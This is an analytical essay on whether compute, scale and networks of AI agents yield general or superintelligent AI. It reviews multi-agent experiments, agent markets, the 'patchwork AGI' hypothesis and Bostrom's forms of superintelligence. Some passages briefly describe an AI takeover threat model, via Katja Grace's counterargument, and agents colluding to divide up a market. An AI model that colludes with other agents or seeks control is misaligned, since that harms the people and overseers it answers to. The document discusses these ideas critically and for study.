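Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a reason why a score might stay flat and then rise sharply. As models grow, they at first get worse at hard questions and better at easy ones, so the average hardly moves. Performance on easy questions then dips before improving steadily, and the average rises sharply once that recovery begins. Wu and Lo use this pattern to predict where the rise will happen. If their method works on future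 models, a real jump in ability could be predictable.

Both sides agree that large models succeed at things small ones almost always get wrong, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in large models. The dispute is about whether these abilities appear suddenly, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, still describes as contested. The evidence suggests that scoring rules explain many of the jumps, but probably not all.

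Sudden jumps in performance may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) criticises the usual definition of emergence for depending on the shape of a graph instead of what happens inside the model. In its thought experiment, researchers have only ever used large models. They have never seen small ones fail, so they have no jumps to explain, but their models have exactly the same abilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports direct evidence of abrupt changes inside models, using continuous measures that avoid the problem of all-or-nothing scoring.

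### Is a jump from 0.5% to 60% a difference in kind?

The jump matters a great deal to users. A program that completes a 50-step job once in 200 attempts is nearly useless, but one that completes it three times in five may be very useful, at least if users can easily check whether the job is done.

But the same arithmetic applies to an old computer with unreliable parts. If each step works 90% of the time, a 50-step calculation will almost always fail. With better parts, each step works 99% of the time and the calculation succeeds about 60% of the time. The repaired computer is much more useful, but nobody would say it has become a different kind of machine. A large jump in success is therefore not enough to show a difference in kind.

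Checking a model's work can produce the same jump without more training. Suppose that a model gets 90% of steps right and a separate program checks each step, catches nine out of ten errors and has the model correct them. If the checker never rejects a correct step, only 1% of steps will still be wrong, and the chance of completing the job is again 60%. For a coding agent, the checker could be an ordinary program that runs tests. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. Real agents can correct earlier mistakes, or make one mistake that leads to several others.

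We can't predict from the general scaling law when a model will make this jump. A model that gets a step right with probability 0.90 has a loss of about 0.105 on that step, and at a probability of 0.99 the loss is about 0.010. If this loss fell only as quickly as Kaplan's law describes for text in general, the improvement would take more than 10²⁰ times as much computation, which nobody could supply. A model that does improve this much must be improving far faster at the task than at predicting text on average.

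The range of tasks a system can do is a more promising basis for a difference in kind. Better parts make the old computer more reliable at calculations it could already attempt, whereas a language model trained to predict text also learns some arithmetic, translation and law, although nobody wrote a procedure for any of them. As Wei and colleagues point out, we probably don't know the full range of tasks such models can do.

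Computation alone doesn't produce this breadth, as SETI@home showed. It also takes a method that can learn many kinds of pattern, and text that contains them. A model that can only read handwritten digits also differs from ordinary software in having learned its procedure, but the difference matters little in practice. Scale may not create this difference in kind, but with enough computation and varied data, the difference can matter a great deal.

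### The 2007 argument about Google

People were arguing about whether scale would produce AI long before today's language models. In February 2007, Google's co-founder Larry Page told a scientific conference that AI would be "a lot of computation" and "not so much … clever algorithms". According to dmodha (2007) in *Google and AI*, Page reasoned that the brain's algorithms are probably not very complicated because human DNA takes up only about 600 megabytes when compressed.

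Two bloggers then took opposite sides on Google's approach. The critic objected to the idea that AI would arrive almost naturally from vast data sets and planet-sized computers. He thought this avoided the real problem of how a system generalises from what it has seen to what it hasn't. By AI he meant a system that could reason, conjecture, plan and carry out its plans, whereas Google seemed to mean a useful tool.

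The defender asked how the critic could know that generalisation needed something more. He suggested that it might come from a very large memory that links related things, which seemed to him at least as credible as the alternatives. He pointed out that recent advances in search, speech recognition, translation and genomics came from finding statistical patterns in very large data sets. For example, programs that compared the genomes of related species had produced predictions that biologists could test. A reply to his post objected that scientists had made those discoveries and the programs had only helped, just as a telescope helps astronomers see but can't discover a planet.

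*Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* followed in June 2007. Its author, who had visited Google and talked to research staff, also doubted that the company was secretly building a general AI. Google's researchers, meanwhile, became more explicit about relying on data. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) advised researchers to use the huge amounts of existing data instead of hoping for hand-labelled examples.

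The critic was right that scale was not enough. In an internal Google email, Lehman (2018) wrote that deep learning had "reset the translation game" and more or less wiped out past advantages. Google invested heavily in the new methods and did well with them, but a small startup still beat its new translator on benchmarks. This should not have happened if only data and machines mattered. Page's remark was only half right, since AI needed a lot of computation, but better algorithms made a big difference to what that computation achieved.

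The defender has done better on the deeper question. Today's language models get most of their abilities by learning statistical patterns from enormous amounts of data, and nobody had to add a separate faculty of generalisation. They can write programs, carry out multi-step plans and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. These abilities are much closer to what the critic meant by AI than to what he called a useful tool. The telescope is also a poor comparison for an agent, which can choose where to look next and change its plan after seeing the result.

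## Can many limited AI systems together amount to a general one?

Running more copies of a finished model does not change what each copy can do, but the group may do more than one copy could. A hundred copies can make a hundred attempts at the same problem, or each can take a different part of it. Some researchers think a network of AI agents could become generally intelligent this way, even if none of its members is. If they are right, that would support the resources argument, because adding running copies, which are a resource, would expand what a system can do as well as how many users it can serve.

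### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 9.6% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and 99% in 459. The attempts differ because a model normally picks each word partly at random. Given enough attempts, a model that rarely succeeds can therefore almost always produce at least one correct answer.

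If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. An average score doesn't show whether p is zero on some problems. For example, two models could each solve 1% of a thousand problems on the first try. One has a 1% chance on every problem, so it will solve about 630 after a hundred attempts at each. The other always solves the same ten problems and never the rest, so it will still have solved ten. Real models probably fall in between. Their attempts are also not fully independent, since identical copies tend to make the same mistakes.

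Somebody also has to find the right answer among all the attempts. This is easy when the answer is a program that has to pass a set of tests, but hard when it is a medical diagnosis or a forecast. Even a good checker may not be enough. Suppose it accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones, and that 1% of attempts are right. Of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right and pass, and about 99 are wrong and pass too, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time.

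Without a checker, the copies can vote, but voting favours whichever answer the model gives more often, right or wrong. On a question with two possible answers, the majority of 101 independent votes is right about 98% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) cite results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where performance rose steadily with the number of agents and reached 89% with five. They attribute this to voting, which corrects individual errors. In their own experiments, on longer tasks, they joined the outputs of independent agents without comparing them. These groups succeeded 37.0% of the time on average, compared with 46.6% for single agents. This shows that extra answers can be worthless if nothing selects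 among them, although it isn't a clean test of repeated attempts, because each member of a group had less computation than the single agent.

Making repeated attempts doesn't distinguish AI from ordinary software either. Bitcoin mining software does almost nothing but make guesses and check each one instantly.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Agents working together could in principle complete a job that none of them could complete alone, however many times it tried. If a job needs both a web search and a calculation, an agent that can only search will always fail at it, and so will an agent that can only calculate, but the two might do it together.

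Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether such teams work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose outputs a program joins together without checking them;
- agents under a coordinator, which hands out the work and checks the results;
- agents that debate as equals until they agree;
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct contact between the others.

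They call the third arrangement "decentralized", but one operator ran all the agents, so it was not decentralised in the sense used here. They tried the five arrangements on six tests, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four tests and eight on the other two, making 260 configurations. The table compares two kinds of team with a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change, independent agents | Relative change, agents with a coordinator |
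|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Over all six tests and all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. (The tests on software and command-line tasks used only 20 problems each, so their individual results are rough.)

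Financial analysis is easy to split into separate tasks. One agent can read news about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less material.

The Minecraft tasks require steps to be done in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite into place and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to craft the wall, and only the third did anything useful. Amdahl's law would predict no speed-up here, but the team did worse than the single agent because it used part of its budget on messages.

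Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computation for reasoning, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent had to itself. The experiment therefore measures the effect of dividing resources, not of adding them, and cannot refute the claim that a thousand agents with a thousand times the budget would beat one agent. A fair test of that claim would also give the single agent the larger budget, since it could use the extra computation to think longer or try again.

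The teams and single agents may not have been fully matched on how much text they used. Teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% compared with 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. Both figures can be right only if the teams used about three times as much text overall, perhaps because the matching left out their messages. If so, the teams did no better on average despite having far more resources.

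### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense because a better agent leaves fewer errors to correct, while the overhead of coordination remains. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds 60% of the time cannot improve by 80.8% without exceeding 100%.

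The 45% threshold is only a tendency. Single agents scored 62.9% on office tasks, yet agents that debated as equals improved on that score by 5.6%. On command-line tasks, single agents scored well below 45%, and adding a coordinator made the results much worse.

The statistics are also weaker than they first appear. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 results and describe the threshold as their most robust finding. But the term that held up best under their stricter checks measures how well a single agent's score predicts the score of any arrangement, which mostly shows that easy tasks are easy for every arrangement. The term that measures whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves was only suggestive after a correction for testing many terms at once. The equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-back configurations, but it predicted success rates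 poorly on a kind of task it had not been fitted to.

Independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53.4% of the time. Checking still matters, since teams with a coordinator left out relevant information they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams.

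### Why more agents can be worse than a few

Getting the members of a team to understand one another quickly takes a lot of work. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of one to eight agents that all used the same model but had different personalities and areas of expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the entire conversation before adding to it. The first agent then wrote the final answer.

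Over three rounds, n agents produce 3n messages. Before each message, the speaker reads all the earlier ones, which makes 3n(3n − 1)/2 readings in total. Four agents produce 12 messages and 66 readings, while eight produce 24 messages and 276 readings. Doubling the group therefore roughly quadruples the text that the models have to process, which is the quadratic growth in token use that Li and colleagues report.

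With the larger models, performance tended to rise and then fall as agents were added. On questions about abstract algebra, for example, a group using Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. These scores come from a version of the test in which Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that the text was equally long for every group size. They wanted to check whether the model was getting lost in longer conversations. The peak remained, so they attribute the decline to coordination rather than length. A different arrangement, in which agents debated more freely, raised the best algebra score to 75.0% with four or five agents, but the score fell to 50.0% with six.

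These percentages rest on only 17 questions per subject, which each group answered three times, so one answer is worth almost two percentage points. At the peak, four agents got 37 of 51 answers right, compared with 33 for eight agents. Li and colleagues also apply their rule only to systems in which at least two group sizes match or beat a single agent, which builds part of the pattern into the definition. Groups of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got steadily worse as agents were added, so they did not qualify.

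Kim and colleagues' results give the general point some independent support. When they varied the number of agents up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals. The total number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. On their fitted curve, going from five agents to ten would roughly triple the total.

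But the total reading need not grow this fast. If each agent reads only a few neighbours' messages, each new agent adds a fixed amount. Li and colleagues mention another team that restricted messages this way and saw performance grow along an S-shaped curve with hundreds or even thousands of agents. The inverted U at eight agents is therefore evidence of a limit on one way of organising a group, not on groups in general. The models tested are also old, and GPT-6 Astra, which learned unfamiliar games with very few actions, may not coordinate as badly as Llama 3.1.

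### A market of agents

A coordinator may become a bottleneck as a group grows, since every decision has to pass through it. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced the coordinator with a market. The agents on a given task all used the same unchanging model and differed only in their instructions, bids and accumulated wealth.

At each step, every agent whose instructions fit the situation enters an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Any reward for solving the task goes to the agent that acts when the reward arrives. Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator 3 and a checker 4, they act in that order, and solving the problem is worth 10. The planner pays 2 into a common fund and receives 3, the calculator pays 3 and receives 4, and the checker pays 4 and receives 10. All three make a profit. If the answer is wrong, the checker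 loses 4. After enough failures it goes bankrupt and leaves. The calculator then has nobody to pay it, so the losses pass back to whichever agents caused the failures.

Each agent pays rent between tasks. The system removes agents that are in debt and makes altered copies of the rich ones. A new agent automatically bids slightly more than its rivals, so it gets at least one chance to act.

Qi and colleagues tested this on school competition mathematics with agents that could each write only short passages. Using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the group rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, compared with 51.9% for the same model working alone without restrictions. The group's average over repeated runs was 43.9%, well below the single agent's score. The formula for repeated attempts applies to reporting the best of several runs, which is a fair measure only if a developer can tell which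 market is best before seeing the test results.

The market did better on other tasks. When the task was to cut the cost of moving data between computer systems, it reached an average cost of 673, compared with 930 for a single evolving coding agent. On financial research, it scored 60% with each agent limited to one of four tools, while a single agent with all four scored 45%. No agent in that market could have done the whole job alone, so the group had an ability that its members lacked.

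But the researchers had created that lack themselves, by taking a model that could use all four tools and giving each copy only one. The result shows that a market can combine abilities split among agents, sometimes better than one agent can use them all. It is weaker evidence that a group can do things its underlying model cannot. The market was also decentralised only in how it chose the next action, since one operator ran the auction and wrote its rules.

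### Is intelligence always social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say that the next great increase in intelligence will come from billions of people and AI agents working together. They think the idea of a single machine mind improving itself to godlike levels is almost certainly wrong. They envisage agents that split a hard problem among copies of themselves, each able to create its own team, and then combine the results.

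Evans and colleagues' main evidence about AI comes from inside single models. In an earlier study, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like a debate, questioning and correcting their reasoning from different points of view. They call this pattern a "society of thought". It appeared without anyone training for it, and strengthening it made the models more accurate.

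This supports the view that disagreement helps reasoning. It fits poorly with the view that future AI will consist of many systems instead of one, because here a single model produced every side of the debate. If one model can hold the debate internally, it avoids the overhead of sending messages between agents, and each side of the debate can draw on everything written by the others.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that separate agents might still be better, provided they approach problems differently. Such a group searches more widely and is less likely to settle too early on a wrong idea. Some members can also take risks while others stay cautious, and it is hard for one agent to do both at once. They draw on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group can outperform a group of the best individual problem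 solvers because the best ones tend to get stuck in the same places.

This argument counts against simply adding copies. A thousand copies of one model have the same blind spots, and giving one a "sceptical" personality does not give it new knowledge. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms, similarly assumes that people have different strengths and weaknesses, while copies of an AI overlap in theirs. In the model, a well-chosen human team can therefore outcompete an AI that is more competent than anyone on the team. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real firms.

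Early results from mixing different AI models, the obvious remedy, are modest. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on the web research test. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. When the members debated as equals, mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. However, these mixtures combined strong and weak models, while Singer and Garzino Demo have in mind members with different strengths.

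### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that have complementary skills but each fall short of AGI. They use AGI to mean a system that can perform any task people can routinely perform.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse them, and A summarises the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. In a large enough network, agents could find new partners for each new task, or buy the skills they lack.

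Tomašev and colleagues expect this for economic reasons. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which gives developers a reason to build many specialised agents. Shared standards then let the agents work together. For example, the Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different developers exchange requests. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays difficult and costly, but it could grow very quickly if connecting them becomes nearly free.

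The change might be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. There might also be no clear moment of arrival, since no single system would be there to test. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for several signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough areas to count as general.
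- The hardest tasks that the best groups can complete become steadily harder.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
- Some agents form stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information and act as lasting "intelligence cores".

The first of these signs bears most directly on intelligence, but it is strong evidence only when the systems gain a wide range of abilities by working together. A calculator and a printer can together produce a printed sum, which neither can do alone, but nobody would call the pair general. The last sign could appear without any intelligence, because any busy computer network contains stable clusters that exchange a lot of data.

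The financial results in Kim and colleagues' study lend the hypothesis some support, since a team with a coordinator did far better than a single agent on a real version of the DeepMind example. But single agents still succeeded about a third of the time, so the team improved on an existing ability rather than creating a wholly new one. The losses on planning tasks raise doubts about generality, because people routinely do things whose steps must happen in order, and a patchwork that fails at them does not meet the definition.

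In long tasks, agents are also more likely to lose something as they pass work to each other, because the small chance of a loss at each handover compounds, like the errors in a 50-step task. Checks can catch many of these losses, but someone has to build them.

A deeper difficulty is that the general ability may come mostly from one agent. In the patchwork, agent A decides which agents to use, much as a person decides which program to use on an office computer. To handle any routine human task, A must understand the request, break it into suitable parts, recognise which agent can do each part and notice when a result is wrong. An agent that can do this for every kind of task is already close to being general, even if it cannot search the web or run code itself. The network may then be better described as a fairly general agent with good tools than as a general intelligence made of narrow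 parts.

Tomašev and colleagues can reply that a patchwork might not need an agent like A. In a market, each member only has to recognise when its own skill is useful, and the payments produce the overall plan. Qi and colleagues showed that this can work on a small scale. But every agent in their market was a language model, so it could read and respond to almost any text. Nobody has shown that a market of programs as narrow as the Mersenne search could produce a general system.

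People may also fill some of the gaps. Tomašev and colleagues still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hires people for narrow or physical tasks but sets the goals and coordinates the work itself. They admit that human participation could make the idea trivial, since almost any messaging service would qualify if people were free to do the difficult thinking.

### The Global Brain Argument

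The philosopher Susan Schneider includes people on purpose. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she gives what she calls the Global Brain Argument, which in outline goes as follows:

1. AI keeps improving until there are one or more "hyperintelligent" systems.
2. At least one of them is a global brain, with a worldwide and well-integrated presence on the internet that includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
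3. People become nodes in this system, both sending information to it and receiving information from it.
4. If all this happens, those people become part of a global brain.
5. Therefore, those people become part of a global brain.

Her example is Google's services, such as search, email, maps and documents, which share data and, increasingly, AI models. A person who watches recommended videos is already a node in her sense, because their choices change what the system recommends next.

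"Hyperintelligent" is broader than "superintelligent" because it also covers what Schneider calls "savant" systems, which can deal with many subjects and far exceed people in some ways but have serious weaknesses in others. She accepts the first premise because she thinks current language models qualify, and she also accepts the third. She is unsure about the second, because a global brain could have hidden capacities, but expects it to become true within five to ten years if current trends continue.

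Schneider concludes only that people will be parts of a certain kind of system. She does not claim that connecting people will produce a superintelligence, that the whole internet will become one mind, or that a global brain would be conscious. Her definition already requires a global brain to have many of the abilities of a human brain, including attention, memory and reasoning by analogy. A worldwide network without them would not count, however large, so the definition gives no reason to think that size or connection produces intelligence.

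She also requires it to be a "complex adaptive system", one whose interacting parts adapt and together produce behaviour hard to predict from the rules governing each part. Economies and flocks of birds are examples. This may well describe a future network of AI agents, but it is a poor sign of general intelligence, since a flock can move in surprising patterns without being able to do arithmetic. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes a more limited claim that fits the evidence better. It argues that societies of agents deserve study in their own right because they are more than larger collections of individual agents. For example, agents with competing interests can collude and divide up a market. This group behaviour is new and may be harmful, but the group need not be more intelligent than its members to produce it.

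### What does the connection add?

Sceptics doubt that connecting systems creates any intelligence at all. An essay in Communications of the ACM, written before today's language models, rejects the idea that a collective intelligence is emerging from the internet. It points out that people wrote the posts, took the photographs and made the links that the supposed global mind contains. On this view, talk of a global brain credits a machine with the work of millions of unpaid contributors.

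The essay also says we might never know whether a collective intelligence is there "or if we have collectively become idiots", because people adapt to technology and may lower their own standards to make an algorithm look clever. They did this when they trusted flawed formulas for judging mortgages.

This second objection is too sweeping for AI agents in general, because observers' impressions don't affect whether a team of agents produces a program that passes the tests. The objection is much stronger against a global brain whose nodes include people. If a network of a billion users and their AI assistants solves a problem, the users may have done the important part, as in Vinge's idea of networks that "wake up" together with their users.

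The objection about credit doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent, because where its knowledge came from is a separate question from what it can do with that knowledge. People also learn most of what they know from others, and we still consider a doctor intelligent even though other people wrote the textbooks.

The best way to find out what connecting AI systems contributes is to compare the connected group with its strongest member, giving both the same tools and total computation. If the group includes people, it should also be compared with the same people working without the AI. Kim and colleagues came close to the first comparison for small teams, and found that connection helped greatly on one kind of task, did serious harm on another and made almost no difference on average. The same experiment would be far harder on the open internet, where different companies' systems share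 services. Schneider warns that even specialists may be unable to tell where one network ends and another begins. If so, it would be unclear which connections to cut.

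## Is a single person the right comparison?

An AI system can do a task better than any unaided person but worse than a company, or than one person with the right program. Suppose a system checks 10,000 contracts for an unusual clause in an hour. A lawyer who spends half an hour on each contract would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A firm with 500 lawyers could finish in ten hours. If the clause always has the same wording, a single lawyer with a search program might match the system.

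The resources argument compares the system with one person working alone, the weakest of these opponents. This is an odd choice for a system that fills a data centre and has learned from the writing of millions of people. Definitions of superintelligence don't settle which comparison is right. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes Nick Bostrom's, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This doesn't specify whether the humans work alone or together, or whether they have computers.

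### Three forms of superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes three ways in which a system could far exceed people:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds any present cognitive system across many general domains.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. It need not be faster than people, or better at what they already do.

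The resources argument supports at most speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. Faster processors let a program do the same work sooner, and more processors let more copies work at once. Neither gives the program a kind of thought it lacked. Vinge made this point with the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. Speed or numbers amount to superintelligence only if the program is already an intellect. Folding@home was fast and had a huge number of parts, but none could do what a human mind does.

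Training complicates this, because using more computation to train a model can give it new abilities. If those abilities went beyond anything people could do in practice, the model would have a degree of quality superintelligence.

Defenders of the resources argument could also draw on Bostrom's account. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", because each suits different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a mind like a good engineer's, running a thousand times faster, might design a better mind. This is plausible for a system that can already do research, but it doesn't apply to Bitcoin, which can't design anything.

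Some people doubt that quality superintelligence is possible. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, a forum post, argues that more speed and memory make existing ways of thinking more powerful without creating new ones. A dragster is much faster than a bicycle, but both are wheeled vehicles. This objection doesn't undermine Bostrom's definition, which concerns only what people can do in practice, whether or not the machine thinks in a new way.

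Making one mind faster usually helps more than adding minds. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. A fast enough mind could also do ten people's jobs in turn. Groups often benefit from their members' different knowledge, but a single fast system could try different approaches one after another.

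Collective superintelligence is also a much higher standard than outperforming one person, because "any present cognitive system" includes companies, governments and whole fields of science. The educational website AISafety.info notes that Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups. A network of AI agents that outperformed every individual but not the best existing organisations would not qualify.

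### Companies outperform individuals too

A large company has far more computing power, memory and data than any person, and it can do many things that no individual can. The resources argument therefore implies that the company is superintelligent, but most people wouldn't describe it that way. This objection is harder to answer than the one about search engines because a company can do many kinds of work. Its employees can write contracts, design engines and negotiate with governments. Requiring a system to have a wide range of abilities would rule out the Mersenne prime search, but not a company like Microsoft.

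Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used corporations to challenge a common argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. In this argument, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be disastrous for people, and the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. Grace replaced "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations also pursue goals, nobody has a reliable way to give them exactly the goals society wants, and they can gather more power than individuals. By the same reasoning, corporations would ruin the future. Most people think corporations cause real problems, but not that they will end humanity.

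Grace accepts that a couple of steps in the argument don't carry over exactly to corporations. There may also be good reasons to treat AI and corporations differently. Perhaps corporations are less dangerous because the people inside restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. In her view, the argument about AI then has to include these reasons, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. AI Impacts asks for the same explanation in its list of arguments. The objection shows that being "more capable than any individual" can't be the whole explanation of why AI would be dangerous, though it leaves open whether AI is dangerous.

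Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that organisations are superhuman only at tasks that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because separate teams can work on the wings, engines and electronics. By contrast, a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion at the board game Go in 2010. It could have chosen its strongest player, but thousands of colleagues would hardly have improved that player's moves.

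Organisations also have no more serial speed than a single person. According to AISafety.info, no number of people working together could program an operating system in one minute. But organisations can prepare in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee reacts no faster than anyone else would, but the company may have spent months or years working out procedures that put the right employee in the right place.

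Yudkowsky thinks that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can combine many people's judgements into a good forecast, but nobody has found an equally good way to combine their plans. He adds that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, which suggests that investors can see mistakes the company failed to avoid.

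These observations are plausible but not measured, and the Go example needs a qualification. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. This is a good example of indirect reach, because DeepMind surpassed the best human players by building a program that played better, not by organising its staff to choose moves.

Einstein invented general relativity, but AISafety.info's article suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to. One reader objected that a group of ordinary minds might imitate a greater one if it were cleverly organised. Nobody can run the experiment with physicists, but thousands of chess players once tried something similar.

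### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, two years after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played an internet game against a World team whose moves anyone could vote on. The sides alternated at one move a day from 21 June to 22 October. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes how the World team worked. Four players aged 14 to 19 served as coaches, each recommending a move independently. About 5,000 people voted, and 90 to 95% of them saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest used an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular analysts, helped by chess programs and databases of solved endgames.

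One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, became the link between the analysts and the voters. Nielsen writes in *Kasparov versus the World* that she was rated lower than two of the other coaches and some of the grandmasters who offered advice. But she spent a lot of time on the forum, putting up with insults and picking out the best ideas. The team surprised Kasparov with a new move on its tenth turn, and after 50 moves it still had a chance of a draw. By then each side had a king and a queen, with one pawn for Kasparov and two for the World.

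The World then made a series of mistakes, often because the vote went against its best analysts:

- On move 51, the bulletin board favoured a king move, but a weaker pawn move narrowly won. Some people claimed that they had rigged the result by voting repeatedly. Microsoft, the host, said that this was impossible, until one participant single-handedly produced 5% of the vote for a move that gave away the queen.
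- On move 52, the bulletin board agreed with Krush about where to move the king. Two other coaches preferred a different square, and their move won by a small majority.
- On move 54, the World pushed a pawn. Analysis after the game suggested that a queen move would have led to a draw. After the pawn move, perfect play would have let Kasparov force checkmate by move 137.
- On move 58, an email delay kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

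The email delay probably only hastened the defeat. *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* reports that a later computer analysis found Kasparov could also have won against Krush's recommended move. But the win was hard to find, and Kasparov missed it in his own analysis right after the game.

The game gives Yudkowsky some support. Thousands of people with computers failed to beat one person, who also had a chess program, and on at least three of those four moves the judgement on the bulletin board was better than the vote. Organisation still helped a great deal. Marko and Haworth credit the unofficial analysts with ideas that saved the team from an early defeat, and a draw remained possible until eight moves before the end. The World clearly played far better than its typical voter. Nobody knows whether it played better than its strongest member, because none of the grandmasters played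 Kasparov alone under the same conditions. Marko was the team's volunteer coordinator, so he was not a neutral observer, and one game is very little evidence.

### What an AI could have that a company lacks

Yudkowsky lists several advantages that an AI might have over a company. Some are now much closer to reality than others.

| Possible advantage | What a company has | What AI systems have in 2026 | What remains conjecture |
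|---|---|---|---|
| Faster serial thought | The normal speed of its members | Much faster reading, writing and programming on many tasks | An equally large speed-up on whole projects |
| High internal bandwidth | Speech, documents and meetings | Very fast links between the processors that run one model | That these links allow it to solve problems no organisation could |
| Coordinated copies | Employees it must recruit and train | As many identical copies as the hardware can run | Perfect cooperation between the copies |
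| Improvement of its own algorithms | New procedures, but the same human brains | Agents that help people develop software and new models | Rapid self-improvement that continues without people |

Speed is the clearest advantage, since a language model can write a page in seconds. *Superintelligence 5* says that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons, but faster components don't make thought faster by the same factor. Covenant-72B, for example, has to do calculations with billions of parameters for each word or part of a word.

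Many projects also include work that faster thinking doesn't shorten. Suppose a research team spends 30% of its time thinking and 70% running experiments. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The AI could save more time by designing shorter experiments or needing fewer of them, but that would require it to think better as well as faster.

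Yudkowsky uses "high internal bandwidth" to mean that the parts of a single large mind could exchange information much faster than people can talk. Someone speaking 150 words a minute conveys about 15 bits per second if each character carries one bit, an estimate that Legg and Hutter mention. Processors training a large model in a data centre may exchange more than a trillion bits in under a second. Many of those bits carry little information, as the compressed messages in internet-wide training show, but the gap is still enormous.

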